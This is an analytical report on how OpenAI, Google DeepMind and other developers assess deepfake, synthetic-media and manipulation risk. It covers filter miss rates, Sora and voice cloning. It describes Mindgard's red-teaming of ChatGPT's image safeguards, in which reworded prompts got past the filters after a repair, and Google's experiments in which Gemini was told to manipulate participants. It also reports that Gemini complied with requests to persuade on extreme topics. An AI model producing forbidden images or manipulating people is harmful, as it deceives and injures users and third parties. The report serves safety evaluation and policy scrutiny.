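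In April, OpenAI set aside the other two tracked categories without testing them. It reasoned that an image model cannot write and run code in a way that would scale up cyberattacks or enable AI self-improvement. It dismissed the cyber risk too quickly, because a person could copy code or an attack plan from an image. The concern in biology was also that a person would act on what an image showed, since an image model cannot make a toxin itself.

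By September, OpenAI had changed the assessment. It gave the image model the biology and cyber tests it uses for language models and told the model to draw its answers, with its reasoning in a visible scratchpad and its final answer beside it. OpenAI graded only the final answer, by the usual criteria. It reports that neither variant of Images 2.5 crossed the High threshold in biology or cyber, but gives no scores. It still excluded self-improvement because image models cannot run code.

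The new method closes the gap in cyber and uses the same questions for image and text models. It may understate an image model's knowledge, since a model can reach the right answer but fail to draw it legibly. It also differs from the April test, in which an expert judged whether a picture would be useful to a novice. A model could do poorly on exam questions and still draw a useful infographic, especially if it had found the contents online. OpenAI kept the High biology safeguards for version 2.5 despite the result, which was sensible because the two tests have little in common.

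Images 2.5 therefore has tier-level safeguards for biology, although it reaches no tier there on OpenAI's own tests. Nothing technical prevents OpenAI from taking a similar precaution with deepfakes, and users already see much the same protection in both areas because the same safety reasoning model blocks both kinds of picture. But the Preparedness Framework forbids OpenAI from releasing a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, while the content policy sets no such condition.

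OpenAI can defend the difference by pointing to the framework's severity threshold. A single accurate recipe could help someone cause harm on that scale, while a single deepfake almost certainly could not. This is a good reason to treat biology as more urgent, but a weaker one for measuring deepfakes less carefully. OpenAI built a separate set of test images for biology and asked a specialist to judge the output, and neither card describes anything comparable for fakes of real people.

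### What the April test found

OpenAI tested the rest of its policy by giving Images 2.0 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, covering violence, sexual content and the other subjects it tracks. A grading model judged every picture, and OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI also recorded whether the prompt check and the image check would each have caught the pictures that broke the rules. The percentages in the last four rows below are shares of those pictures.

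| Result for Images 2.0 | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The thinking-mode total is larger because the first run produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI repeated the prompts to get a better estimate of recall.

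OpenAI emphasizes that, overall, 99.1% of pictures in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode were either harmless or caught. In standard mode, the generator produced a forbidden picture more than a fifth of the time, and the filters stopped nearly all of them. In thinking mode, it produced far fewer forbidden pictures, but the filters missed one in eight of those.

The filters may work just as well in thinking mode, because the reasoning model has already made the obvious cases harmless and the violating images that remain may be subtler and harder to catch. But the good overall result in thinking mode depends heavily on the reasoning model. If users find a way to stop it from softening their requests, the filters will have to catch more of the violating images, and OpenAI's figures do not measure how well they would do that.

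Some pictures are evidently difficult for both checks, so adding a second check helps less than one might expect from the separate figures. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 violating pictures and the prompt check missed 156. They both missed the same 27, compared with about 20 if they had failed independently.

All of these figures also depend on an automated grader that applies OpenAI's own policy. An image that an outsider would call a harmful deepfake therefore counts as safe if the policy permits it or the grader misses the problem.

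### What changed in September and November

OpenAI tested two variants of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison. It reported three outcomes for Images 2.5: a safe picture, a blocked request or picture, and an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. In version 2.6, which has the same two variants, Flare is faster and Sunburst is more detailed and consistent.

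| Share of test prompts that led to an unsafe picture being shown | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

None of the differences in this table is statistically significant, though the new variants look better overall. OpenAI compared the systems using McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes. Few prompts led to unsafe pictures, so there were few such differences to test. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts. If that is the size of the set, the apparent fourfold improvement from version 2.0 to Sunburst is a drop from four unsafe pictures to one.

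Images 2.0 had a failure rate of 0.87% in the April card (27 missed pictures out of 3,112) and 1.64% in the September card. OpenAI does not explain the change, which could come from harder prompts, a different grader or different safeguard settings, so the rates in the two cards are not comparable.

The November figures need the same caution. Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic-language news report on the release, describes the results in the 2.6 card. In OpenAI's test of 3,077 difficult prompts, unsafe pictures got past the safeguards in 1.72% of cases for Sunburst and 2.14% for Flare, or about 53 and 66 pictures. Both rates are higher than those in the September card, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference overall between the new variants and their 2.5 counterparts.

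These percentages cover only still images. According to Arab48, OpenAI notes in the 2.6 card that a GIF can break the rules through its movement or frame order even if every frame would pass on its own. OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but says it still finds such violations hard to detect.

### Deepfakes in the "Other" row

Neither the April nor the September card gives an error rate for deepfakes. In the September results, "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" are in the row labelled "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to break the safeguards, and requests based on images. Sunburst failed 1.64% of the time in that row, and all, some or none of those failures could be fakes of real people. OpenAI also doesn't say where it counts a picture that fits several categories, so a sexual deepfake might appear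 in the sexual row and a fake of a candidate in the political one.

This is an odd place for a danger that the same card singles out as new. Adding a separate row would take OpenAI little work, since it must already have labelled the prompts to know what the category contains. Readers could then see whether protection against deepfakes was improving as the pictures became more realistic.

The results for sexual prompts show how much depends on the filters. With Sunburst, OpenAI's checks blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and only 10.4% ended in a safe picture. For political prompts, the checks blocked 9.2%, and 90.4% ended in a safe picture. The generator itself apparently does little to prevent sexual images, so a person who got around the checks would face few other obstacles.

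OpenAI has not published a rate of unsafe pictures, overall or for any category, above which it would delay a release. A risk tier does not necessarily set such a threshold either, but it does require OpenAI's leaders to judge whether the safeguards against a named risk are sufficient.

### Why the test rates do not give a number of harmful pictures

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that users create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, up from the more than 3 billion that OpenAI announced in September. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had independently audited the September figure. Multiplying the weekly total by an error rate of 1% or 2% would not give a valid estimate of how many unsafe images users create, because those rates apply to prompts that OpenAI wrote to defeat its safeguards, while most users request ordinary images such as birthday cards and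 product photographs.

A proper estimate would need the share of real requests that resemble the test prompts, which OpenAI has not published. If, for illustration, that share were one in 10,000, a 1% failure rate would let through about 4,000 unsafe pictures a week. If it were one in a million, the number would be 40.

The test rates can also make the system look safer than it is against a determined user, who can reword a failed request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 40%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI may notice the pattern and suspend the account, but a 1% failure rate is still less reassuring when the user can keep trying.

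OpenAI has published more detail about a related safeguard, a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Its model card, released on November 16 (OpenAI, 2026), has separate sections on offline tests, online evaluation, performance across demographic groups, and the choice of the final version. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed this as a rare step. They wrote that platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images, and that the makers had been slow to publish evidence that these worked. Others can use the tool more effectively and improve it when they know its error rates.

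Tests on ordinary traffic matter because when abuse is rare, even a low error rate can make most alerts false. Suppose 10 images in a million are abusive, and a classifier catches 9 of them but wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. The ChatGPT Images cards do not report how often the policy checks block harmless requests. That omission also matters for deepfakes, because an overly cautious filter blocks satire and ordinary photo editing, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to loosen it.

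### Tests by outsiders

Outside tests suggest that fixed prompts miss some of what users can do. Mindgard, a British company that looks for ways around AI safeguards so that developers can fix them, slightly altered a popular joke prompt. ChatGPT responded with images of gore, sexual posing and nudity, although the prompt did not specify a subject. The BBC reported the findings in June 2026, in an article that the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline carried as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

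Those pictures showed invented adults, but Mindgard had found in earlier research that ChatGPT could also produce nude images of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image as evidence that another method still worked.

Mindgard reported the later discovery to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. The researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, with little success, and it did more only after the BBC made contact. In the fuller response included in Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, combined automated systems with human review, and prohibited sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content. Further small changes to the prompt still produced troubling pictures.

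Mindgard's work does not yield an error rate because the reports omit the number of failed attempts. The company also sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from striking results. The BBC withheld the prompt, for good reason, so readers cannot repeat the test. The reports name the chat model, GPT-5.4, but not the version of the image generator. The findings still establish that the safeguards could fail to block content that OpenAI's policy forbids, and that they could fail again after a repair. A fixed set of prompts cannot measure the risk of failure after a repair well, since real attackers change their prompts after each failed attempt.

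OpenAI's figures for political images are also a weak guide to election risk, because they measure how well the company enforces its own policy. A low violation rate may reflect strict enforcement or a permissive reading of the rule. To tell which, outsiders would need to see the political prompts and the images that OpenAI's grader passed as safe.

Someone could also use the generator to forge documents, which need not show a person. Its skill with text, which led OpenAI to worry about infographics, would help with forgery too. OpenAI's cards do not say which category covers forged documents, but wrongdoing would be the natural place, and both new variants had their highest failure rates in that category in September.

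### How OpenAI marks its images

OpenAI also marks what its tools produce with provenance data, because some deceptive pictures will get past any filter and others will become deceptive only when someone posts them with a false caption. Images 2.0 attached C2PA metadata and an invisible watermark. OpenAI combined the watermark with internal tools for assessing whether a picture had come from its products.

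With Images 2.5, OpenAI adopted SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, for pictures made through ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API. Version 2.6 uses both C2PA and SynthID. Sharing a watermark is useful because a newsroom or platform could in principle check pictures from both companies for the same signal.

Platforms routinely strip metadata, and taking a screenshot or re-encoding the file also removes it, as The Next Web noted. A watermark is part of the picture and can survive some of this, though watermarks vary in robustness. OpenAI presents the two as layers and accepts that there is no single solution. Because either can be lost, a missing mark is not evidence that a picture is genuine. A surviving mark shows only that an AI tool was involved, so it does not distinguish a harmless retouched portrait from a faked picture of a scandal.

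## Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation, and other developers' lists

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its frontier safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. It set a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. The level covers a model that changes what people believe and do while they talk to it. Most deepfakes fall outside it because the people a deepfake deceives usually don't interact with the model that made it.

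### What the level covers

The threshold first appeared in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) as "harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)", and its wording has not changed since. The left column below splits the definition into its five parts, in order.

| Wording of the level | Faked video of a candidate | Cloned voice in a fraud | Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) |
|---|---|---|---|
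| "Possesses manipulative capabilities sufficient to enable it to" | Doubtful, because a person usually chooses the message | Yes if the model plans and holds the conversation; doubtful if it only supplies the voice | No |
| "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" | Possible, though evidence of large effects is weak | Yes, if it works on many victims | No, because the image does harm without changing anyone's mind |
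| "in identified high stakes contexts" | Probably, as public policy | Probably, as finance | Unlikely |
| "over the course of interactions with the model" | No | Only if the victim talks to the model | No |
| "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | Possible in a national election | Only if many separate frauds count together | Only if many separate injuries count together |

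The phrase about interactions excludes more deepfakes than any other part of the threshold. A voter who sees a faked video on social media is watching a file that someone else made and posted, and has not interacted with the model. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) confirms this narrow reading by describing the level as concerned with "direct human-AI interactions".

Whether the level covers a cloned-voice scam depends on whether the victim interacts with the model. If a criminal clones a young woman's voice and sends her father a recorded plea for bail money, the case falls outside the level because the father has interacted only with a recording. If the criminal instead sets up a voice agent that phones the father, answers his questions and adapts its story, the father is interacting with the model. A call in which the criminal speaks through a live voice changer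 is harder to place, but the model alters only the sound, and a human does the persuading.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account of Google's testing method, treats deception as a special case of manipulation. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. A convincing fake can do that, so the exclusion does not depend on faked videos being a different kind of influence. But the paper distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices. A man who threatens to publish a generated nude image of a woman unless she pays him is coercing her, so even this wider concept of manipulation would not obviously cover him.

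Google's baseline makes it easier to count harm from synthetic media than OpenAI's does. Google DeepMind defines "additional" harm in a footnote as harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Harm from a new image generator can therefore count even if older generators already make good fakes. But Google, unlike OpenAI, does not put a number on severe harm, so outsiders cannot tell how many frauds or NCII victims would be enough, or whether Google would add them together.

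Google also defines the risk area as a whole more loosely, covering models with strong manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm. An organised campaign of faked videos might fit that description. But the safeguards depend on the level, which is defined more narrowly.

Google does not explain why it limited the level to interactions. One good reason would be that a model adds something new in conversation, where it can answer each person's doubts at almost no cost. Like OpenAI, Google could also argue that tests before release cannot capture how content spreads, although the propaganda experiment described earlier did measure the effect of text that people only read. The limit makes testing more manageable, but it leaves out a propagandist who uses a model to produce text or video for other people to see.

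### The safeguards and the April 2026 update

A model that reaches the level triggers two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect its weights, the parameters that someone could copy and run without Google's controls. Deployment measures make the model harder to misuse once people outside Google have access.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, recommends "Security Level 2+" for manipulation. Google starts with level 2 on a scale by RAND, a research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. These protections include background checks, searches for tampering in the training data, and a team that can respond to an attack at any hour.

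The deployment process has four steps:

1. Google develops safeguards for the dangerous ability, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, suspending accounts or verifying users' identities.
2. It tests how easily people can get around them and estimates the remaining risk.
3. It writes a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level.
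4. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before Google releases the model widely.

Google's examples of deployment safeguards do not include watermarks or other provenance data, although Google makes the SynthID watermark. The omission is consistent with a threshold focused on conversation, since marking a file would do little to protect someone whom a chatbot is manipulating in real time.

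Google expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so it did not recommend stricter security. It can also accept weaker security if comparable models have no better protection, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. When it estimates the remaining risk of a release, it considers what other public models can do. A rival's weakly protected model could therefore make a release by Google look less risky, even though Google defines the level itself against a world without generative AI.

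The April 2026 update, version 3.1, raised the recommended security for manipulation from level 2 to 2+, as it did for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It also introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks of significant but not severe harm. This lower threshold could suit synthetic media, because the documented harms are serious but usually occur in separate incidents. Google created tracked levels for CBRN threats and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not for manipulation. It says it may add others as it develops its threat models.

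*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis by Frontier Risk, judged the update an improvement, particularly because of the tracked levels and stronger security. It criticised the new governance section as thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. This criticism applies especially to manipulation, because Google decides which contexts are high-stakes, how much harm is severe and how close a model is to the threshold.

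### How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google has done considerably more to test manipulation than OpenAI describes in its 2026 governance document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. In the adversarial condition, 421 people talked to a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them of a particular position, with the option of using a set of manipulative techniques. The other 189 people formed the control group and read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position.

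Participants rated their opinion numerically before and after. Google also measured whether they were willing to sign a related petition or donate to a related cause. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro had a significantly greater effect than the flashcards. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often.

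Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical capability level. The results were also not close to the alert threshold, an earlier warning point meant to give Google time to respond before a model becomes dangerous. The report does not give the manipulation alert threshold as a number, so readers cannot tell how much room remained. A study of a few hundred people can also miss a modest improvement, so the lack of a significant difference between the two models does not rule one out.

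Akbulut and colleagues later published a much larger set of results for Gemini 3 Pro, from nine studies with 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). Each study dealt with public policy, personal finance or health. About a third of participants read information cards, and the rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model.

Akbulut and colleagues gave the model two kinds of hidden instruction. In one group, they told it to pursue a goal using specified manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it the goal without asking for manipulation, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The cards were also one-sided, which made the comparison harder for the model than balanced cards would have.

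Participants then faced small decisions that seemed real. In the policy study, American participants could give up some of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group. In the finance study, participants could stake extra money on the investment strategy they had just chosen. The campaign group and investment funds were fictitious, as the researchers told participants afterwards.

In finance, both versions of the chatbot changed more people's positions than the cards did and persuaded more people to stake money. In public policy, both versions changed opinions and raised willingness to sign a petition, but did not significantly increase donations. The model was least effective in health, where the version without manipulation instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

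Telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its policy replies containing manipulative techniques from 8.8% to 30.3%, but often made no significant difference to how much it influenced them. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with smaller changes in opinion. A company that only counted manipulative phrases could therefore badly misjudge how much influence its model has.

Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. The 610-person test behind Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro used only UK participants, so it was a narrow basis for judging a model available worldwide.

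These experiments measure influence well, but they cannot show directly whether a model would cause severe harm. Researchers cannot ethically trick people into ruining themselves, so Akbulut and colleagues used low-stakes experiments as an indicator of larger risks. It takes considerable expert judgement to infer from results involving a small bonus whether a model poses a danger on the scale of Google's framework.

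By design, the studies provide almost no evidence about synthetic media. They used only text, and Akbulut and colleagues did not assess the use of a model to make deceptive content that someone else distributes. Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro is therefore not evidence that its images or voices are harmless. King writes that Google next plans to investigate how audio, video and image inputs affect manipulation. That could help with assessing persuasive voice agents and video calls, but if the tests still took place within a conversation, they would not cover a faked clip shared online.

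### Willingness to persuade, and a newer model

Outside researchers found a weakness that Google's main test was not built to measure. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused on the most extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without being jailbroken.

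This seems to conflict with Google's report, in which outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and harm to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. The two groups may have counted different things, since a calmly worded attempt at persuasion need not look overtly harmful. Differences in their prompts may also explain the different results.

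Neither result establishes whether Gemini 3 Pro reaches the critical capability level, because a model can comply with requests to argue for something terrible and still persuade almost nobody. But Google would rely on refusals as one of its safeguards if a later model did reach that level, so Kowal and colleagues' finding is relevant to how well prepared the company is.

Google published a 217-page safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model had reached various frontier safety thresholds. Mowshowitz also complained that he often could not tell what the reported scores meant. The Gemini 3 Pro verdict was for a weaker model and should not be carried over to Argon.

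### Google's image and video generators

Google's best-known media generators are Nano Banana, a line of image models in the Gemini family, and Veo, which makes video. Google's framework does not clearly require a manipulation assessment for either.

Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It defines frontier models as general systems that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and whose reasoning and ability to act are near or above those of Google's other models. Veo fits this definition poorly because it is a specialised video generator. The definition does not consider how realistic a model's output is, although realism is what makes a deepfake dangerous.

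Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A version of Nano Banana built on Gemini 3 Pro could therefore fall under Gemini 3 Pro's assessment. That would not help much with deepfakes, because no participant in the manipulation test had to judge a generated photograph.

Google may also check models that are not at the frontier to decide whether they need a full assessment. One factor it considers is their modality (text, images, sound or video). Google could therefore bring Veo into the process, but it doesn't have to. If it did, it would need a different manipulation test and probably a different definition of the level.

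### What other developers list

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It identified help with biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research as the dangerous capabilities common to many of the policies, and did not include synthetic media.

The table below covers six developers. Five entries use the frameworks in force during 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and NVIDIA's frontier AI risk assessment. Companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ. The xAI entry comes from the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which applies the company's framework to a particular model.

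| Developer | Main risk categories | Manipulation or synthetic media listed? | Media generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research | Neither | No image or video generator |
| Meta (2025) | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | Neither | Images and video |
| Microsoft (2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy | Neither | Images and voice |
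| Amazon (2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research | Neither | Images, video and voice |
| xAI (2026) | CBRN; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation | Manipulation | Images and video |
| NVIDIA (2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Manipulation | Video and voice |

None of the six has a category for synthetic media. That omission matters less in practice for Anthropic, because it had no image or video generator. There is also little connection between making media generators and listing manipulation as a risk. Amazon, for example, makes all three kinds of generator but does not list manipulation.

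xAI assesses harmful manipulation as a capability alongside CBRN and cybersecurity, but an assessment does not necessarily come with a threshold that would block a release. A manipulation category also would not cover NCII, including the sexualised images of real people that users made with xAI's Grok.

Developers have given few reasons that address deepfakes directly. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. That position was reasonable at the time. Google's experiments have since weakened it for conversational persuasion, but not for images and video, which Google did not test.

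Meta's list is short because its 2025 framework covered only catastrophic outcomes. OpenAI partly based its own criteria on the ones Meta used, so deepfakes face much the same obstacles under both frameworks.

Google DeepMind describes its framework as an addition to its other safety practices, which deal with risks below the severe level. This is a fair response to the charge that the company ignores deepfakes, but it does not explain why manipulation through conversation should have a critical capability level while manipulation through faked video, which could reach just as many people, has none.

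## Sora 2 and voice cloning, where access was limited without a tier

OpenAI has restricted the use of its video and voice models without assigning them a risk tier for deepfakes. When it launched its video generator, Sora 2, in September 2025, it blocked most videos of real people, then relaxed one of the main blocks within six months. In 2024 it withheld its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, from the public, but by 2026 it was offering selected customers a similar ability. OpenAI decided each case separately and never published a level of danger at which it would impose or lift a restriction.

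### The launch limits on Sora 2

Sora 2 generates video with synchronised speech and sound. OpenAI released it with an iPhone app, also called Sora, in which people could make clips and share them in a social feed. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists the use of people's likenesses without consent and misleading videos among the new risks. OpenAI responded with several limits:

- only invited users had access at first;
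- nobody could upload a video, or a photograph showing a realistic person;
- users could not generate public figures from a text description;
- Sora blocked videos of any other real person unless that person had opted in.

People opted in through a feature called cameo. A user recorded her face and voice in the app and chose who could put them in videos. She could later withdraw permission and could see every video that included her, including other users' unpublished drafts. OpenAI ran extra checks on these videos for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

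The other checks resembled those on OpenAI's image generator but also covered a transcript of the speech. Videos carried signed provenance data, and downloaded videos also had a visible moving watermark.

To test these checks, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people trying to get forbidden videos. It ran the prompts through a version of Sora 2 that did not refuse requests, then measured how well the production safeguards classified the results. The table shows error rates calculated from the success rates OpenAI reported.

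| Type of content | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content using a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The right-hand column is useful because a filter that blocked everything would score a perfect 0% in the left one. OpenAI's later image cards have no equivalent. The likeness row is the closest OpenAI came to giving an error rate for sexual deepfakes in Sora 2. In that row, about one unsafe video in 60 got past the checks. OpenAI does not report how many prompts were in each row, so readers cannot tell how precise that figure is.

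The table has no row for impersonation, fraud or false news footage, although OpenAI named deception as one of the main risks. OpenAI explains that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for a classifier to detect. For example, a staged street protest might be a scene from a drama or a fake news report. This explanation applies much less to the ban on public figures, because testers could have asked for a hundred famous people and counted how many appeared.

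OpenAI published the Sora 2 system card five months after dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The card does not mention the framework, who approved the launch limits, or what evidence would justify removing them.

### Misuse and NewsGuard's test

The Sora app quickly became popular and, as AP (2026) put it, raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere. OpenAI banned videos of public figures but made an exception for historical figures, which early on led to users making crude and racist clips of Martin Luther King Jr. On October 16, 2025, after his estate complained, OpenAI paused videos of King and said representatives of other recently deceased public figures could also ask it to block those figures' likenesses.

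OpenAI also failed at times to enforce its ban on depicting living celebrities without their consent, which had been in place from the start. The actor Bryan Cranston found that Sora users had generated his face and voice without his consent, and he raised it with his union, SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its controls, and the two sides announced this jointly on October 20.

That October, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims that were already circulating. Sora produced convincing videos for 16 of the claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Some showed a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots, a toddler in the custody of US immigration officers, and a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company would not sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard also found that a free online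 tool could remove the visible watermark in about four minutes.

The 80% is compatible with OpenAI's report that it blocked 95.5% of forbidden political videos, because the two tests measured different things. OpenAI counted how many videos that broke its rules got through, while NewsGuard counted how many false stories it could illustrate, whether or not the video broke a rule. The ballot clip needed only an invented official, so a safeguard against copying real people's faces would not have stopped it. The clip is still a deepfake in the sense that matters for an election, because it gives a convincing but false picture of a real country's vote.

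NewsGuard tested a small sample of twenty claims, which it chose itself, and did not measure whether anyone believed the clips or how far they spread. The test does show that OpenAI's launch limits, which mostly protected identifiable people, did little to prevent clips of fabricated events.

### The March 2026 rules and the end of Sora

By March 2026 OpenAI had reversed its ban on uploading photographs of real people. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens*, reports that users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they attested that the people shown had consented. OpenAI moderated these videos more strictly than those made through cameo, by then renamed "characters", and they always carried a watermark when shared. It applied even stricter limits when a photograph showed a child or someone who looked young. It still blocked depictions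 of public figures except through the character feature.

The change weakened the consent rule considerably. The person shown in a character had to take part in creating it, but for a photograph OpenAI relied on the uploader's word. A man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend would presumably lie about her consent. The stricter moderation might still have blocked a sexual video of her, but a clip that showed her drunk at work or saying something she never said would have been harder to catch, since neither is obviously forbidden to anyone who doesn't know the facts.

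There was little time to judge whether these rules worked. On March 24, a day before Mitchell's article appeared, OpenAI announced it was closing Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives April 26 as the closing date for the website and app and September 24 for the API, which let developers build Sora into their own products.

OpenAI discontinued Sora to narrow its focus and free up staff and the large amount of computing power Sora used, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The company did not give safety as the reason. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) said the research team would keep working on simulating the world, to help develop robots. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, reports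 that OpenAI also dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT and wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney.

Closing the product prevents new Sora deepfakes more reliably than any filter could, but it doesn't remove existing ones. The controls inside the Sora app cannot delete copies that people have downloaded and posted elsewhere. Field's article also covers complaints from civil society groups that victims were left without redress for continuing harms.

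### How a short recording becomes a clone

OpenAI began restricting cloned voices well before it released Sora 2, and the way cloning works helps explain its caution.

A developer trains a voice model on recordings of many speakers, together with transcripts. The model learns to predict how a given text sounds in a given voice. Most of what it needs is common to all speakers of a language, such as how one sound runs into the next and where a sentence rises or falls. Comparatively little information about pitch, tone, accent and rhythm distinguishes one speaker from another.

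To clone a voice, a user gives the trained model a short sample. The model extracts the features that distinguish the speaker, or uses the recording directly as an example to match, then generates speech in that voice from whatever text the user types. The model usually needs no further training, so a few seconds of audio from a voicemail greeting or a social media clip can be enough.

OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that Voice Engine could produce natural speech closely resembling a person's voice from a single 15-second sample. It had developed the model in late 2022 and was already using it for ChatGPT's preset voices, but it let only a small group of partners clone voices, citing "the potential for synthetic voice misuse" (quoted in FlowingData, 2024).

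The danger was easy to picture because, in January 2024, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. OpenAI said that it wanted to start a public discussion and that small-scale tests would help it decide whether and how to release Voice Engine widely, but it did not specify what result would lead to a wide release. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), published that June, still left open whether OpenAI itself would ever deploy the model widely.

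Microsoft took a similar position on VALL-E 2, a speech model it described in 2024 as a research project it had no plans to turn into a product. Both companies held back a model without relying on a risk tier, but neither committed to doing the same with the next one.

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, describes Voice Engine as still a research preview, with an audio watermark. The watermark appears in a part of the document about "non-frontier risks", so OpenAI had separated the main technical safeguard for cloned voices from its frontier work even before it stopped tracking persuasion in its framework.

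### Impersonation in the GPT-Live cards

OpenAI's current voice models belong to the GPT-Live family, introduced in July 2026, and can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the models as designed for conversation and not for imitating people. In ChatGPT they speak in one of nine preset voices, with safeguards against copying a real person. On July 31 OpenAI added the SynthID watermark to supported audio.

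For OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), internal and external testers tried to make the models misbehave without the product's filters, on subjects including impersonation, scams and manipulation. OpenAI reports that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default", so it concentrated on problems such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

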